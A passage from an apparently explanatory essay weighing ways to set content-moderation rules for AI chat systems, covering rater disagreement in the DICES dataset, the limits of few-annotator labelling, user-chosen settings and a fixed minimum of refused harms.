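Critics of this approach can point out that some of the disagreement among raters is carelessness, and that the operator still has to block or allow each message. Gordon's team addressed the carelessness by estimating how consistently each person labels similar text and filtering out the inconsistency. An operator could also send disputed messages to a human reviewer or show the reply with a warning.

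Cost is a harder objection to answer. Even with 104 raters per conversation, DICES has only 23 Black raters, so the 70% figure for Black raters on the lynching example has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. Delaval and colleagues prefer a few qualified annotators, because voting hides minority views. But one person labelled their difficult comments, so the dataset records only that person's view of them.

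The third option is to let communities or individuals choose their own settings, as Kumar and colleagues suggest for individuals. But members of a community seldom all agree, and a hostile community could switch off protections that its targets need. People also often want their choices to apply to others. In 70% of cases where participants in the survey did not want to see a comment, they thought nobody should be able to post it.

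A fixed minimum would meet part of this objection. The operator could refuse to write a fake bank message whatever the user's settings, because pensioners would bear the harm. It could still let adults decide how much swearing they want in a story that only they will read. This is probably the most workable of the three for private chats, but it needs a classifier that can tell these harms apart and understands the user's language. No setting would make Qwen3Guard useful for detecting implicit hatred in Hindi written in Latin letters.
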